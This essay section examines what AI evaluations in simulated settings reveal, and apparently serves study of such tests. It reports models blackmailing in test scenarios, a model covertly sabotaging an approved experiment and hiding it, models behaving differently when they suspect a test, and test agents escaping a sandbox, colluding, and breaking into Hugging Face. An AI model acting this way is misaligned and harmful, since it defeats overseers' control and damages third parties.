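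The score also means less if developers have trained a model on similar stories. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that such training could reduce misbehaviour across three such scenarios from 22% to about 1%, but didn't reduce it in a broader set of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike those it had trained on, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

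Kutasov and colleagues got better results than the previous method by training a model on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. This reduced misbehaviour in the blackmail-type scenarios by about as much, with roughly a tenth of the text or less, although the training never put the model itself in a difficult position. The model also did better in the broader tests, which is some evidence that the training changed its behaviour generally and not just in the blackmail-type scenarios.

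Later models are also problematic test subjects because the scenario is famous. A model from 2026 may have been trained on accounts of the affair, the replacement and the blackmail before it receives the emails. Kutasov and colleagues chose models for their experiments whose original training came before Anthropic published the scenario.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for new situations. In one, a model works on a research project at a fictional AI laboratory and objects to an experiment that the project leader has approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. One other model hid an unauthorised change once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs altogether. Several of those ten blocked or altered the experiment but told the team.

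In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote that it might be in an evaluation, more often than any other model did. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. So Opus 4's tendency to behave better when it called the situation a test doesn't seem to hold for every model, though these numbers are very small. Lynch and colleagues add that they developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that other models might have failed in a version tailored to them.

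### Does an act count if the system takes it to be unreal?

The blackmail runs are arguably weak evidence of how a model would treat a real executive. A novelist who writes a blackmail letter for a character hasn't blackmailed anyone and may be an honest person. Kutasov and colleagues give this comparison some support, since they think the model treats the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as such stories usually go. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on fiction about well-behaved AI systems, together with documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, reduced the blackmail rate of an experimental model from 65% to 19%.

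On this view, if a model suspects that a test scenario is fictional, the test measures how the model tends to continue stories. In Davidson's terms, its output might be intentional under the description "continuing the story" but not under "threatening Kyle Johnson", if a program can have intentions at all.

A simulation can reveal a system's disposition, meaning what it does when it receives a certain kind of input, whether or not the system takes its surroundings to be real. A model that writes a threatening email in a simulation may be telling a story, as a novelist does, but a novelist doesn't post the letter. If someone connects the same model to a live mail server and it receives similar emails, it may well produce a similar message, and a real person will then receive a threat. That person is no safer if the model was telling a story, because his safety depends on the model's disposition.

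The two views are easier to reconcile if a model's disposition can depend on signs that it is being tested. When Opus 4 calls a situation an evaluation and behaves well, that is good evidence about other situations it would call evaluations, including live ones it misjudges, but weak evidence about situations it would call real. Similarly, a threat made in an apparent fiction shows what the model may do in any live setting that looks like a story, and real offices sometimes do, because they can contain affairs, rivalries and sudden dismissals.

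Events outside simulations have also made the fictional reading harder to accept. Lynch and colleagues cite the agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh as a real-world warning sign, because it was trying to pressure him into reversing a decision. The case is only partly comparable because the operator's role is uncertain, but the agent attacked a real person and real people read what it published.

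### The test that reached Hugging Face

A system can also correctly conclude that it is in a test while its actions affect people outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had reduced their usual safeguards to find out the most they could do. OpenAI (2026) described the environment as "highly isolated", but the agents reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

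The agents were looking for answers to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved in unapproved communication between July 7 and July 13. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but hadn't told them to leave the test or break into another company's servers.

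The damage was real but limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several company credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets. The agents also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems, though OpenAI says that its products and customers' data were unaffected. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies the event as an incident, not merely a hazard, because it directly harmed property.

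Much of this effort didn't even help the agents in the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but had concluded that the marking would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the break-in, despite its serious extravirtual effects, had no intravirtual effect.

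Some agents' written reasoning suggests that they didn't simply mistake Hugging Face for part of the exercise. One noted that it was attacking a third party and that this was arguably unauthorised. Another wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused, before a fellow agent told it to go ahead, with a deadline of six minutes. These passages are open to the same doubts as Opus 4's remarks about being in an evaluation, but they count against the idea that a system that knows it is in a test will treat everything it does as unreal.

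The incident also bears on ability. Earlier tests on simulated networks had indicated that recent models could carry out long, multi-step attacks, and OpenAI concluded that these abilities apply in real-world settings. Although unplanned, this is a very direct comparison between a simulation and the world outside it.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It withdrew the main model involved from research use, delayed some of its training, and promised more isolated test environments and closer monitoring. On November 16, California sued the company. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general's office, which called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given that OpenAI had chosen to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, among other remedies. IBTimes UK's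 *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure doesn't mean there were 80 attacks.

No court has yet ruled on these claims. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson replies that the lawsuit singles out one company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

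### Closed to whom?

OpenAI had intended its environment to be closed, and for a weaker program it might have been. The same sandbox can contain one model but not another. Whether an environment is simulated therefore depends partly on the system inside it, as well as on who relies on the results.

This is a problem for any scheme with a "simulated" class, such as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. Testers assign the class before the test, often to decide how much supervision a system needs. But they can't be sure the class is right without knowing what the system can do, which may be what they are testing. The problem is worst for tests of hacking, where completing the task requires many of the same skills as leaving the environment.

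If an agent's environment is everything its output can affect, then Hugging Face's servers were part of these agents' environment before anyone at OpenAI realised it. The word "simulated" described what the designers intended. A more careful description would state which connections the environment has, which systems people have tested in it, and when they last checked. For the egg-buying program, the label "simulated" fits a test machine with no network connection much better than one that can reach only the few websites it needs for updates.
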